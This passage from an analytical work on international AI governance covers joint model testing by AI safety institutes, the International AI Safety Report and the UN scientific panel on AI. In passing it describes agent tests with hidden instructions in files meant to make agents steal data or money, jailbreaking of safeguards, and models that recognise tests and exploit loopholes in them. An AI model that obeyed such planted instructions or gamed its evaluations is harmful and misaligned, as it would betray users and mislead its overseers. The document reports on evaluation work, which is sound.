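The members first agree on a model and a set of tasks, usually from public benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test questions. For a test in several languages, they translate the tasks, often by machine, and native speakers correct the translations. They then fix settings such as the maximum length of the model's answers, the instructions it receives, and the temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each piece of text. One or more institutes run the model and log what it does.

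The members then score the answers. A program can check a sum, but deciding whether a reply is harmful takes judgement, so they have used a second language model as a judge and asked people to check its decisions. Finally, they compare their results and search the logs for the causes of any differences.

Suppose two laboratories give the same model the same 100 tasks. The model always solves 40 of them, never solves another 40, and solves each of the remaining 20 half the time. Laboratory A allows one attempt at each task and has people check the answers, so it should report a score of about 50. Laboratory B makes three different choices, all defensible.

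| Laboratory B's choice | Effect | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Allow five attempts at each task and count any success | The chance of failing an uncertain task five times is 1 in 32, so about 19 of those 20 tasks count as solved instead of 10 | 59 |
| Let the model write longer answers | The model completes 5 tasks that it could never finish before | 64 |
| Use a language model as the scorer | The scorer accepts 6 wrong answers that a person would have rejected | 70 |

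Both laboratories are honest, but a minister who saw only the 50 and the 70 could reasonably think they had tested different models.

The network has published three rounds of joint tests.

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks; two for cyber tasks |
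| Tasks | School mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge | 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks; 119 cyber tasks |
| Languages | 14, in the general knowledge test | English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu | English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, for fraud and data leaks |
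| Institutes that ran the models | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea; UK, EU and Australia for cyber tasks |
| Other participants | Remaining members gave advice | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and UK | Canada, Japan and Kenya |

### The pilot

The results of the first round are in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The members knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to show differences between good models, but they were testing their own procedures more than the model.

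On the mathematics problems, Singapore's institute first reported that the model got 89.9% right, while the British institute reported 94.8% and the American one 96.4%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. After sharing their code and logs, they found that the gap came from different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and from how their software extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so almost all of its difference from the American result came from how the institutes ran the test.

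The countries' scores on the reading test differed, and no correction could remove the difference. The score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gave. Britain reported 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the others used basic instructions. The American score is probably a better guide to what the model can do, and the British score to how it performs for someone who puts less effort into the instructions. The members found it more informative to report a range of scores from different approaches.

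Only the American institute ran the general knowledge test. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English. The members concluded that native speakers could help them design fairer tests, and they made languages the subject of the next round.

### Ten languages

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published the first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), on the first day of the Paris summit, with Singapore, Japan and Britain as lead authors. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full technical report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts. Singapore's institute ran them on the models, and each institute had its own people judge the replies in one to three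 languages.

On average, the human judges found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards generally worked slightly less well outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its rules. On privacy, however, each model did worse in English than in its best other language, by about 8 points for one and 14 for the other.

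The language model used as a judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15% in Telugu. Most often, they disagreed about replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful help, because the judge treated the warning as sufficient. In one case, a user wanted to run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The tested model explained the practical requirements and recommended getting legal advice. The judge rated this reply acceptable, but the human annotator thought its level of detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

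Some disagreements came from differences in national law. Canada's annotators pointed out that T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt about copying it no longer tested whether a model would help somebody break the law there. Even if institutes agree on the temperature and the scoring software, they still have to decide whose law defines harm, which functionalism's critics would recognise as a political choice within a technical task.

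The numbers are rough because Vij and colleagues based them on a single run in each language, and most languages had few annotators. They recommended repeated runs, clearer rules for borderline cases, and prompts adapted to each culture instead of translated literally.

### Tests of AI agents

The third round was the network's largest. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, which Singapore and Britain led. In both, evaluators had to judge a series of actions as well as a final answer.

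Singapore's tests gave each agent simulated tools, such as email and search, and three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. The rest were innocent requests that a careless agent could handle badly, for instance by posting a list of tweets without noticing that one contained a password.

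One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages and the other about 23%. These scores measure competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail an innocent task by using a tool incorrectly. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. Incompetence may also have made the agents look safer. Canada's annotators found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that this was because they were worse at following any instructions in Farsi. The annotators expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

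Scoring was harder than in the previous round. Of the two language models used as judges, one disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The participants' chapters also differ slightly on the better agent's pass rate in English, which is 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's, with no explanation for the difference.

The cyber tests used capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to solve a security problem to find a hidden piece of text. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) names the AI Office as one of the three members that ran the tests. The United States did not take part, but its centre had written the version of the harder benchmark that the participants used.

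The evaluators varied one setting at a time and gave the agents ten attempts at each task. Most changes made little difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. But raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier benchmark by about 39%, although the report's closing summary names the wrong model. South Korea's institute had found no significant effect from temperature in the fraud and leak tests, so the result of one test is a poor guide to the right settings for another.

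Repeated attempts made a large difference to the results, as they did for Laboratory B. On the easier benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts but not others, and the other model did the same on 39.

Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one task mentioned a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real one was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's, though many of those tasks were still solvable. Seah and colleagues advised evaluators to check that every task is possible, try out settings on a few tasks first, and raise the token limit until extra tokens no longer help.

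That last piece of advice has held up better than the figure of 2.5 million. Newer agents make better use of extra compute, so a shared method that fixed the limit in 2025 would have started to underestimate their abilities within about a year.

The third round of joint tests showed that agents can mishandle sensitive data even when nobody is attacking them (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). Singapore and South Korea followed up on this finding without the rest of the network, testing agents in common office and customer service tasks. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) summarizes the work. This is a small example of one task leading to another, as functionalists expect, but the follow-up was a project between two governments and created no new work for the common body.

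### British and American joint tests

The most demanding joint tests took place outside the network. In late 2024 the British and American institutes together evaluated two American models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and o1 from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute published the results on 19 November and 18 December. The companies had to show unreleased products to two governments, which had to work on them together. The network has never published a test of that kind.

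The two institutes were still testing models together in July 2026, when they examined Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never gained complete control of the target program (a full exploit), while the leading American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

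This test was politically much easier than the ones in 2024. The model was already public, and neither government had to reveal anything about a company it wanted to protect. Both also had an interest in knowing how far China's developers had progressed. The British institute's publication list includes no joint evaluation of an American model after o1.

The institutes have continued to cooperate and wrote a joint paper on how to analyse the logs of AI systems. But there is no public evidence that they have carried out a full joint evaluation of an unreleased American model since December 2024. They may have done more in private, as their work on Anthropic's safeguards suggests.

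### Eight points of agreement

In February 2026 AISI published eight points on which the network's members had agreed after their San Diego meeting:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before designing it.
- Explain the methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
- Choose between testing a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, depending on the purpose.
- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
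- Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
- State the uncertainty and make the test resemble real use.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

Careful researchers in most fields would accept nearly all of this, and no member had to give anything up to agree to it. The agreement was still useful, since three well-equipped institutes had reported different scores in the pilot partly because they had not settled such matters in advance. The last point was also one of the main lessons of the multilingual round.

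Besides whether every test needs a theory of how harm would occur, the members left four questions open: what evaluators with little money should do first, how much they should publish, how flexible a standard report form should be, and how to test a complete product instead of the model inside it. By July, France, Canada and Singapore had each written a paper on one of these. According to AISI, Singapore's paper on complete products recommends realistic test environments and measuring how a system reached its result as well as the result itself. The papers give the views of individual institutes, and none dealt with the report form, although a common form would make it much easier for a government to see what a foreign test had covered.

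### The guidance of July 2026

The network, now abbreviated as NAAIMES, completed its first joint guidance in time for the Seoul meeting in July. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that assess models for governments and businesses. AISI divides the advice into four parts.

Evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure and then look for existing benchmarks that measure it. They should check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard, and consider whether the model saw them in training.

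**Comparability.** Evaluators should always score different models by the same criteria. They need to keep the instructions and settings identical only if that suits the evaluation's purpose, because an instruction that works well for one model may work badly for another.

**Elicitation.** Evaluators should try different instructions and settings on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, the members suggest exploring with two to five questions, then using 70% to 80% of the questions to make adjustments and 20% to 30% for the final score. According to NAAIMES, using the same questions for both is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

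Evaluators should begin with small trial runs, keep full logs and record the exact model version. They should also look for signs that the model has cheated or realised it is being tested.

Following this advice would have exposed the errors in Singapore's first mathematics score but not resolved the disagreement over reading. The American and British testers could both have followed it and still reported 82.7 and 73.3, as long as they explained their choices. Readers would then understand the gap, but a regulator that needed a single number would still have to choose one.

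The guidance covers only automated tests that use existing benchmarks, the simplest part of the members' work. Safety institutes typically run four kinds of evaluation, and the guidance leaves out two of them, red-teaming and uplift studies, and most of the problems specific to a third, agent testing. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results. The members chose automated tests partly because new evaluators will probably start with them, and they may cover other kinds later. For now, they have no common guidance for the tests that most concern their governments.

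### An American draft behind the common text

Much of the guidance comes from NIST AI 800-2, the American centre's draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST asked for public comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and intended it for voluntary use by developers, organisations that deploy AI and outside evaluators. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

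The network's text covers the first two in much the same order and has no separate section on the third. It is written more narrowly for outside evaluators and gives them extra advice on elicitation. The members repeatedly refer readers to the American draft for details, and their bibliography still lists it as an initial public draft. NIST can revise those details without asking the other nine members.

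Mitrany would see nothing wrong with the best-prepared member doing most of the drafting. But the American centre's mandate includes helping to ensure US dominance of international standards, and the guidance serves that aim with very few resources. Other members get a competent text they did not have to write from scratch. Their reliance on it is better evidence of American influence than of the network having authority of its own.

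The guidance is voluntary. The members phrased it as advice about what evaluators "should" do and provided no inspections, certificates or penalties. The Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) describes it as a document that aims to help evaluators. The members did not promise to follow it in their own tests. They mention in a footnote that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires valid and reproducible evaluations, but that requirement would exist without the network.

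Voluntary guidance can gain authority if buyers require it or evaluators find that it makes their results more credible. Four months after publication, it is too early to know whether either has happened.

### Accepting somebody else's result

No institute is publicly known to have accepted another's evaluation of a frontier model in place of its own, but the members have relied on each other within the joint exercises. In the multilingual round, Singapore ran the models for the other institutes and relied on them to judge replies in languages its own staff might not have known. In the cyber tests, Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse runs that others had carried out. A functionalist could fairly count this division of labour as a beginning, but no government had to make a decision about a model based on a partner's work.

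Under the July guidance, evaluators should compare an early sample of their own results with published scores, including the developer's, and investigate any large difference. A foreign result can therefore help an institute find a mistake in its own test, but the institute still has to run that test.

Companies might prefer a single test, and the data company Scale AI advertised something close to this when it became an evaluator for the American institute. Its *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* said that developers could test a model once and share the results with a global network of institutes. But Scale was selling the service, and no one has to accept a shared result. In 2026 Microsoft still made separate arrangements with the American and British governments, as its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes.

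Governments have solved a similar problem for chemicals. Since 1981, OECD members have accepted each other's safety data if the laboratory used agreed test methods and followed good laboratory practice, which national inspectors check. This arrangement, known as mutual recognition in other fields, saves companies from repeating expensive tests, while each government still decides how much risk to accept and whether to allow a chemical.

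An equivalent for AI would need a much more exact method than the July guidance provides. For each kind of test, the institutes would have to agree on the number of attempts, the computing limit and the scorer, and revise all three as models changed. They would also have to show that they get the same results, for example by regularly each testing the same model separately and comparing scores only afterwards. The pilot did something like this with easy questions, but the network has published no such comparison for the dangerous abilities of a frontier model.

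The institutes would then have to be sure that they were discussing the same product. A government can learn little about the version on sale from a result for a model without safeguards, and a hosting company can change a model's behaviour by running it in a compressed form. The receiving institute would need to know whether the tested model had safeguards and how it was run and, if it had doubts, see the logs. It might also need to see the test questions, because it would otherwise have to take the score on trust, but evaluators often have to keep the questions secret.

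Developers would have to let institutes share test results with one another, because their agreements are with individual institutes. Governments would have to promise to use a partner's result even when it was inconvenient. OECD members had a strong reason to promise this for chemicals, because their laws already required the tests and companies were paying for the same work several times. Few of the network's members require frontier model testing by law, so most have no compulsory test that a foreign result could replace.

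## The International AI Safety Report

Governments risk less by supporting the International AI Safety Report than they would by relying on each other's tests. The Report reviews published research, so developers don't have to open unreleased models and institutes don't have to share confidential results. This makes it easy for many countries to take part, including China, which is outside the testing network but has a nominee on the Report's advisory panel. But because taking part requires so little, a government's support is weak evidence of whether it will act on the findings.

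### Who controls the text

The UK government published the Report's rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), three months after the governments at Bletchley asked for the Report. The rules give the chair, Yoshua Bengio, the final decision on what the Report covers, who writes it and how it is worded.

Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers. The second edition had more than 30 writers, led by Stephen Clare, an independent researcher, and Carina Prunkl of the French research institute Inria. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe two rounds of review. Outside specialists check early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to the senior advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers consider all the comments and use the ones they find appropriate.

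Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one member of the advisory panel, as can the EU, the OECD and the UN. Many of the nominees are officials. The UK government's July 2025 list of members included Canada's chief science adviser, a Commerce Department lawyer for the United States and a Sony executive for Japan, alongside professors from Brazil, Chile, China and India. Members are expected to promote the findings in their own countries.

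The panel must meet at least twice while each report is being prepared. If its members cannot agree on a passage, Bengio decides. A member who still objects can have the objection recorded in a footnote or an appendix, but no member can block publication.

Most of the secretariat works at Britain's AI Security Institute. The second edition lists nine staff there and five at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. The secretariat recruits writers, collates comments and organises the panel. The British government owns the copyright. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) denies that industry or government influenced the first edition's content. Since companies and government nominees commented on drafts, this can only mean that the writers were free to reject their comments.

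The rules forbid policy recommendations, so the writers can describe a safeguard and the evidence that it works, but they cannot urge governments to require it. Because the field moves quickly, they may cite work that has not been peer reviewed if they judge it to be of high quality. That allowance gives the chair and writers considerable discretion, since developers produce much of the evidence about frontier models.

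### Five publications in 21 months

| Publication | Date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | A first review of what general-purpose AI can do and the risks it poses |
| First edition | January 2025 | Abilities, risks and ways to reduce them, including bias, privacy, copyright and the environment |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | Gains from models that reason step by step, and their effect on biological and cyber risks |
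| Second Key Update | November 2025 | Technical safeguards and companies' safety frameworks |
| Second edition | February 2026 | Risks at the frontier, with new scenarios for 2030 |

The interim report, *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues), drew on 75 experts. The first full edition drew on about 100, and the British government translated its summary into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish.

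Within nine months, parts of that edition were out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they had begun the Key Updates because a yearly report was too slow. Between January and August 2025, for example, the length of software task that the best systems could complete in half of their attempts rose from about 40 minutes to more than two hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon.

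In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a problem they call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those that wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The main findings explain why the dilemma is hard to escape:

- AI's abilities are improving quickly but unevenly. Systems that reach gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad still miscount objects in a picture.
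- Criminals and groups linked to states use AI in cyberattacks.
- Tests before release have become less reliable, because models increasingly recognise a test and exploit loopholes in it.
- Experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems.
- Safeguards are improving, but attackers still get past them fairly often.

Bengio and colleagues used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to consider how AI might progress up to 2030. They thought it plausible that progress would slow, continue at the same rate, or accelerate sharply if AI began to speed up AI research.

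The cyber findings went out of date fastest. According to a February 2026 summary on the law firm blog Inside Privacy, AI mostly helped attackers prepare and was not yet carrying out attacks entirely on its own. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's 32-step simulated attack, and by December two OpenAI models had beaten the institute's hardest cyber range without human help. These were simulations, so they do not contradict a finding about real attacks, but a minister who relied on the February text would have had a poor idea of what the newest models could do.

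### Plans after the second edition

In January 2025 the British government said it had agreed with the participating countries to keep the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". A year later the secretariat was still mainly in the British institute. Moving it would be a harder test of functionalism than any the Report has faced, because Britain would have to give up staff and control it now holds alone.

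Although Bengio now also co-chairs the UN panel, he said at the India summit on 20 February 2026, "I'm committed to continue supporting such reporting", according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The press release for the second edition gave no date for a third, but the same interval as between the first two would put it in early 2027.

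According to Digital Watch, Bengio suggested at the same session that policy options be added to the Report. Scientists would set out several possible measures and the likely consequences of each, without choosing among them. This would make the Report easier for ministers to use and need not break the rule against recommendations. It would also make it harder to keep the writers' work separate from politics, because they would have to decide which options to list and which drawbacks to count.

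### The comparison with the climate panel

The UK government drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for the Report's principles, but what governments control differs between the Report and the IPCC.

| Step | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | 195 member governments | The UK government commissioned it and owns the copyright |
| Outline | Governments agree on it in a joint session | The chair decides |
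| Authors | Governments and observer organisations nominate candidates; a bureau of scientists elected by governments chooses | The chair chooses |
| Review | Experts comment first, then experts and governments | Specialists, the advisory panel, senior advisers, companies and civil society comment |
| Approval of the summary | Governments approve every line by consensus, with the authors present | The chair decides |
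| If a government objects | It can hold up a sentence until everyone accepts the wording | Its nominee can ask for a note of dissent |
| Time | The latest full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023 | About 15 months from the Bletchley summit to the first edition |

IPCC authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, but governments can still remove material from the summary. In Berlin in 2014, governments cut graphs that sorted countries' emissions by income group, because the grouping might have affected negotiations over who should pay for reductions. The graphs remained in the longer report, which fewer people read.

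The International AI Safety Report does not need line-by-line approval from governments. The interim report came out about six months after the Bletchley summit, and a Key Update could follow when the evidence changed. Negotiating each line among 30 governments, including China and the United States, would have taken much longer and might have led to vaguer findings on cyberattacks or military risks.

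Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later. No government has approved the Report in this way, so a minister who dislikes a conclusion can truthfully say that the government never agreed to it.

Even line-by-line approval does not oblige anyone to act. In October 2018 governments approved the IPCC's summary on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Katowice, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report. The IPCC's procedure therefore produces some commitment, but it takes a long time and probably produces less commitment than it appears to.

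The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise for the UN panel. A council could amend the text by a two-thirds majority. It would try to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds majority would be enough if that failed. This would give governments enough control to care about the result without letting any single government block it.

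### The American refusal

When the second edition appeared on 3 February 2026, Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back it, though he said the US government had commented on earlier versions. He played down the effect on the Report but said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

The government's reasons are unclear. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments more generally, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. But the United States signed the New Delhi declaration later in February, so it was still willing to endorse some international texts on AI. The Commerce Department, whose lawyer had been the American nominee, did not respond to a request for comment.

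A change of president does not fully explain the refusal either. The American nominee was still on the panel list when the British government updated it in July 2025, almost six months into Trump's term. The list in the second edition has the same countries and organisations except for the United States. In October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl claimed the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) listed 29 nations and the same three organisations.

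In practice, a government "backs" the Report by nominating someone to the advisory panel and letting its name appear in the Report. It does not have to accept the findings. The Report states in a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, or of individual writers. It also describes the panel's feedback as technical only. The United States therefore withheld little by not backing the Report, but this was still a political choice, since every other country on the list was willing to back it.

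The press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) describes the second edition as "backed by" a panel with nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations". The total is right, but only 29 are countries. Two days later the Office reissued the release "for completeness", adding a link and a quotation from the Indian technology minister but correcting nothing about the United States. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* had used almost the same phrase the previous November, so the wording was not a way of hiding the American absence.

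American experts kept contributing after their government left. Many of the second edition's writers worked at American universities and research groups, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI provided reviewers. Their continued involvement is one advantage of a procedure that gives governments so little power. Under the IPCC's consensus rule, American delegates could have held up the summary until other delegates changed it or gave up.

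The refusal means that the Report failed the test of survival in the United States, where it matters most because most of the leading developers are American. The Report did survive the change from a Conservative to a Labour government in Britain, which pays for much of its production. Kanishka Narayan, Labour's AI minister, wrote a foreword to the second edition.

### Who uses the Report

Governments and researchers cite the Report. Peter Kyle relied on it when he explained to Parliament the renaming of the British institute. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) presents the findings to Australians and names the country's panel member, a research director at its national science agency. A footnote in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the second edition together with the UN panel's report. In the month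 of publication, Inside Privacy predicted that regulators would use the Report as a reference point.

Summit texts are a worse sign. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote a foreword to the second edition, and the publishers timed the edition to inform the New Delhi summit, but the declaration that governments adopted there two weeks later did not mention it. The first edition had done little better. Hemmadi (2025), in *Bengio says Canada can’t go it alone*, wrote that the response was "muted" because governments had turned to competing for dominance in AI.

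Some documents do more than cite the Report. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists research proposals drawn from the Report and other recent frameworks and revised with comments from researchers, companies and governments. In June 2025, the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which helped shape the state's law on frontier models, used the Report's first edition as evidence.

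Neither case shows that the Report changed a decision. The Singapore document concerns what scientists should study and is not binding. California's experts drew on many sources, and the state's legislators had been debating frontier AI since early 2024, before the interim report came out.

The spread of company safety frameworks had causes other than the report, though it is the easiest case to misread. These frameworks describe how a developer will test its models and what it will do if they become dangerous. The second Key Update reports that the number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12. But Anthropic had published one in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and 16 companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to write them.

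There is no clear public record of a government or developer making a significant sacrifice because of the Report. When Andy Burnham called for a global agreement in November 2026, he read to Parliament from a letter by the directors of his own national institute. The directors could assess current models and tell him what worried them most, while Bengio's writers cannot give advice. Bengio accepts this division of labour. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he argued that AI was advancing faster than methods of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

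Bengio thinks the Report has influenced the debate more than particular decisions. In his view, people argued about AI risk mainly from opinion and theory when Britain commissioned the Report in 2023, and the discussion had become much more mature by 2026. This is plausible, but it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the Report, because much else happened in those years, including real cyberattacks that used AI.

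### An epistemic community

Peter Haas, a political scientist and the son of Ernst Haas, studied how experts influence governments without formal power over them. In 1992 he defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share some values, an understanding of the problem's causes, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim for policy.

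Haas's best-known case was the effort to clean up the Mediterranean, which began in the 1970s. Governments that disagreed about much else adopted a common plan, and marine scientists and ecologists helped carry it out. Haas found that governments went furthest where these experts had gained influence inside the state administration, and that this influence mattered more than any power of the international body.

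The people involved in the Report resemble such a community in some ways. Bengio and three of his senior advisers, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, hold four of the fourteen seats on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, who wrote for the second edition, had been lead writers of the California report. Many members of the advisory panel work for a minister or a national agency. These people may therefore carry the Report's findings from one job to another, in which case a count of citations would understate its influence.

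However, the writers lack some of what Haas described. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another senior adviser, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has dismissed such fears. The writers agree more on standards of evidence than on what is likely to go wrong, and the rules prevent them from pursuing a common policy as a group.

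Peter Haas's idea also differs from Mitrany's in that scientists can gain influence without any government passing authority to an international body. This would be true of the Report if officials in ten countries acted on its findings because they knew and trusted the scientists. Such an arrangement can be fragile. Once the US government took its nominee off the panel, the Report lost its official contact in Washington, whatever individual American officials thought of it.

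### Objections to the selection and scope

Bengio is an unusual choice for a neutral chair, because he campaigns for stronger rules. Hemmadi reports that Bengio wants developers to disclose more about their models and submit to independent auditors or insurers. Bengio also runs LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. Since he chooses the writers and has the final word on the text, a sceptical government could suspect that he would favour alarming evidence.

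The list of contributors is the best reply to the charge that the report is advocacy. Sayash Kapoor wrote for the second edition and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, although both are prominent critics of the view that AI is about to escape human control. The report also includes findings that a campaigner might have preferred to omit, such as the lack of a significant effect on overall employment and the limited evidence that AI manipulates people on a large scale. Bengio also separates his roles in public, and told Transformer when he was speaking as a researcher and not as chair.

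The geographic spread of the writers is harder to defend. Almost all those who wrote the second edition worked for organisations in North America or Europe, and the clearest exception was Concordia AI, a Beijing group. The senior advisers included two from Tsinghua University in Beijing, one from Brazil and one from Chile, and the advisory panel was much more geographically diverse, but advisers can only comment. The IPCC's selection rules require regional balance among the authors themselves, and the report's chair, who was free to choose his own team, could have done more to achieve it.

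Other objections concern what the Report leaves out. It has always been about general-purpose AI, so it barely covers specialised systems, such as software that screens applicants for jobs or benefits. The second edition is narrower still, concentrating on "emerging risks" at the frontier and dropping bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition had covered. People already harmed by a biased system might reasonably ask why their problem became less important.

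Bengio and colleagues answer that a rigorous review is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that they wanted to complement the new UN panel instead of repeating its work. They also kept some wider social questions, in sections on jobs and human autonomy. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser and former White House science official, argued in Delhi that such risks deserve attention because manipulation, anxiety about jobs and weaker social ties could together threaten democracy.

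It is more surprising that the second edition has no separate section on concentration of power. Bengio, who has the final say on the Report's scope, told Transformer that people pay too little attention to the chance that AI will create monopolies or help politicians entrench themselves.

Mitrany would not have objected to dividing the work between two bodies with different tasks. The subjects dropped from Bengio's report now depend largely on the UN panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) states that the panel's first report covers human rights and the environment as well as security.

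## The UN scientific panel and China's position

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, gave the panel a mandate that Bengio's Report has never had. China supported the appointment of the panel's members, and the United States voted against it. Their positions are reversed in the testing network, which the United States helped found and China has not joined.

### A separate origin

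The panel originated within the UN, not from the Report. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, and a year later it recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. According to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), governments accepted both ideas in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly created the two bodies in August 2025, acting by consensus according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States demanded a vote on another text that day but not on this one.

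Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the scientists. Oweke, a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that these countries wanted some say over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules, so they left the panel's leaders to write them. In the IPCC, the climate panel, member governments decide the rules.

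Guterres recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates (Digital Watch, *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list, and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*). Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China (WTOP, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

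The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel cannot regulate anything. The US government may have feared that a harmless technical body would gain power over time, as Mitrany hoped such bodies would, or it may have wanted the UN to do less.

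Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity, but governments still treated the list as political.

### What the panel may examine, and who pays

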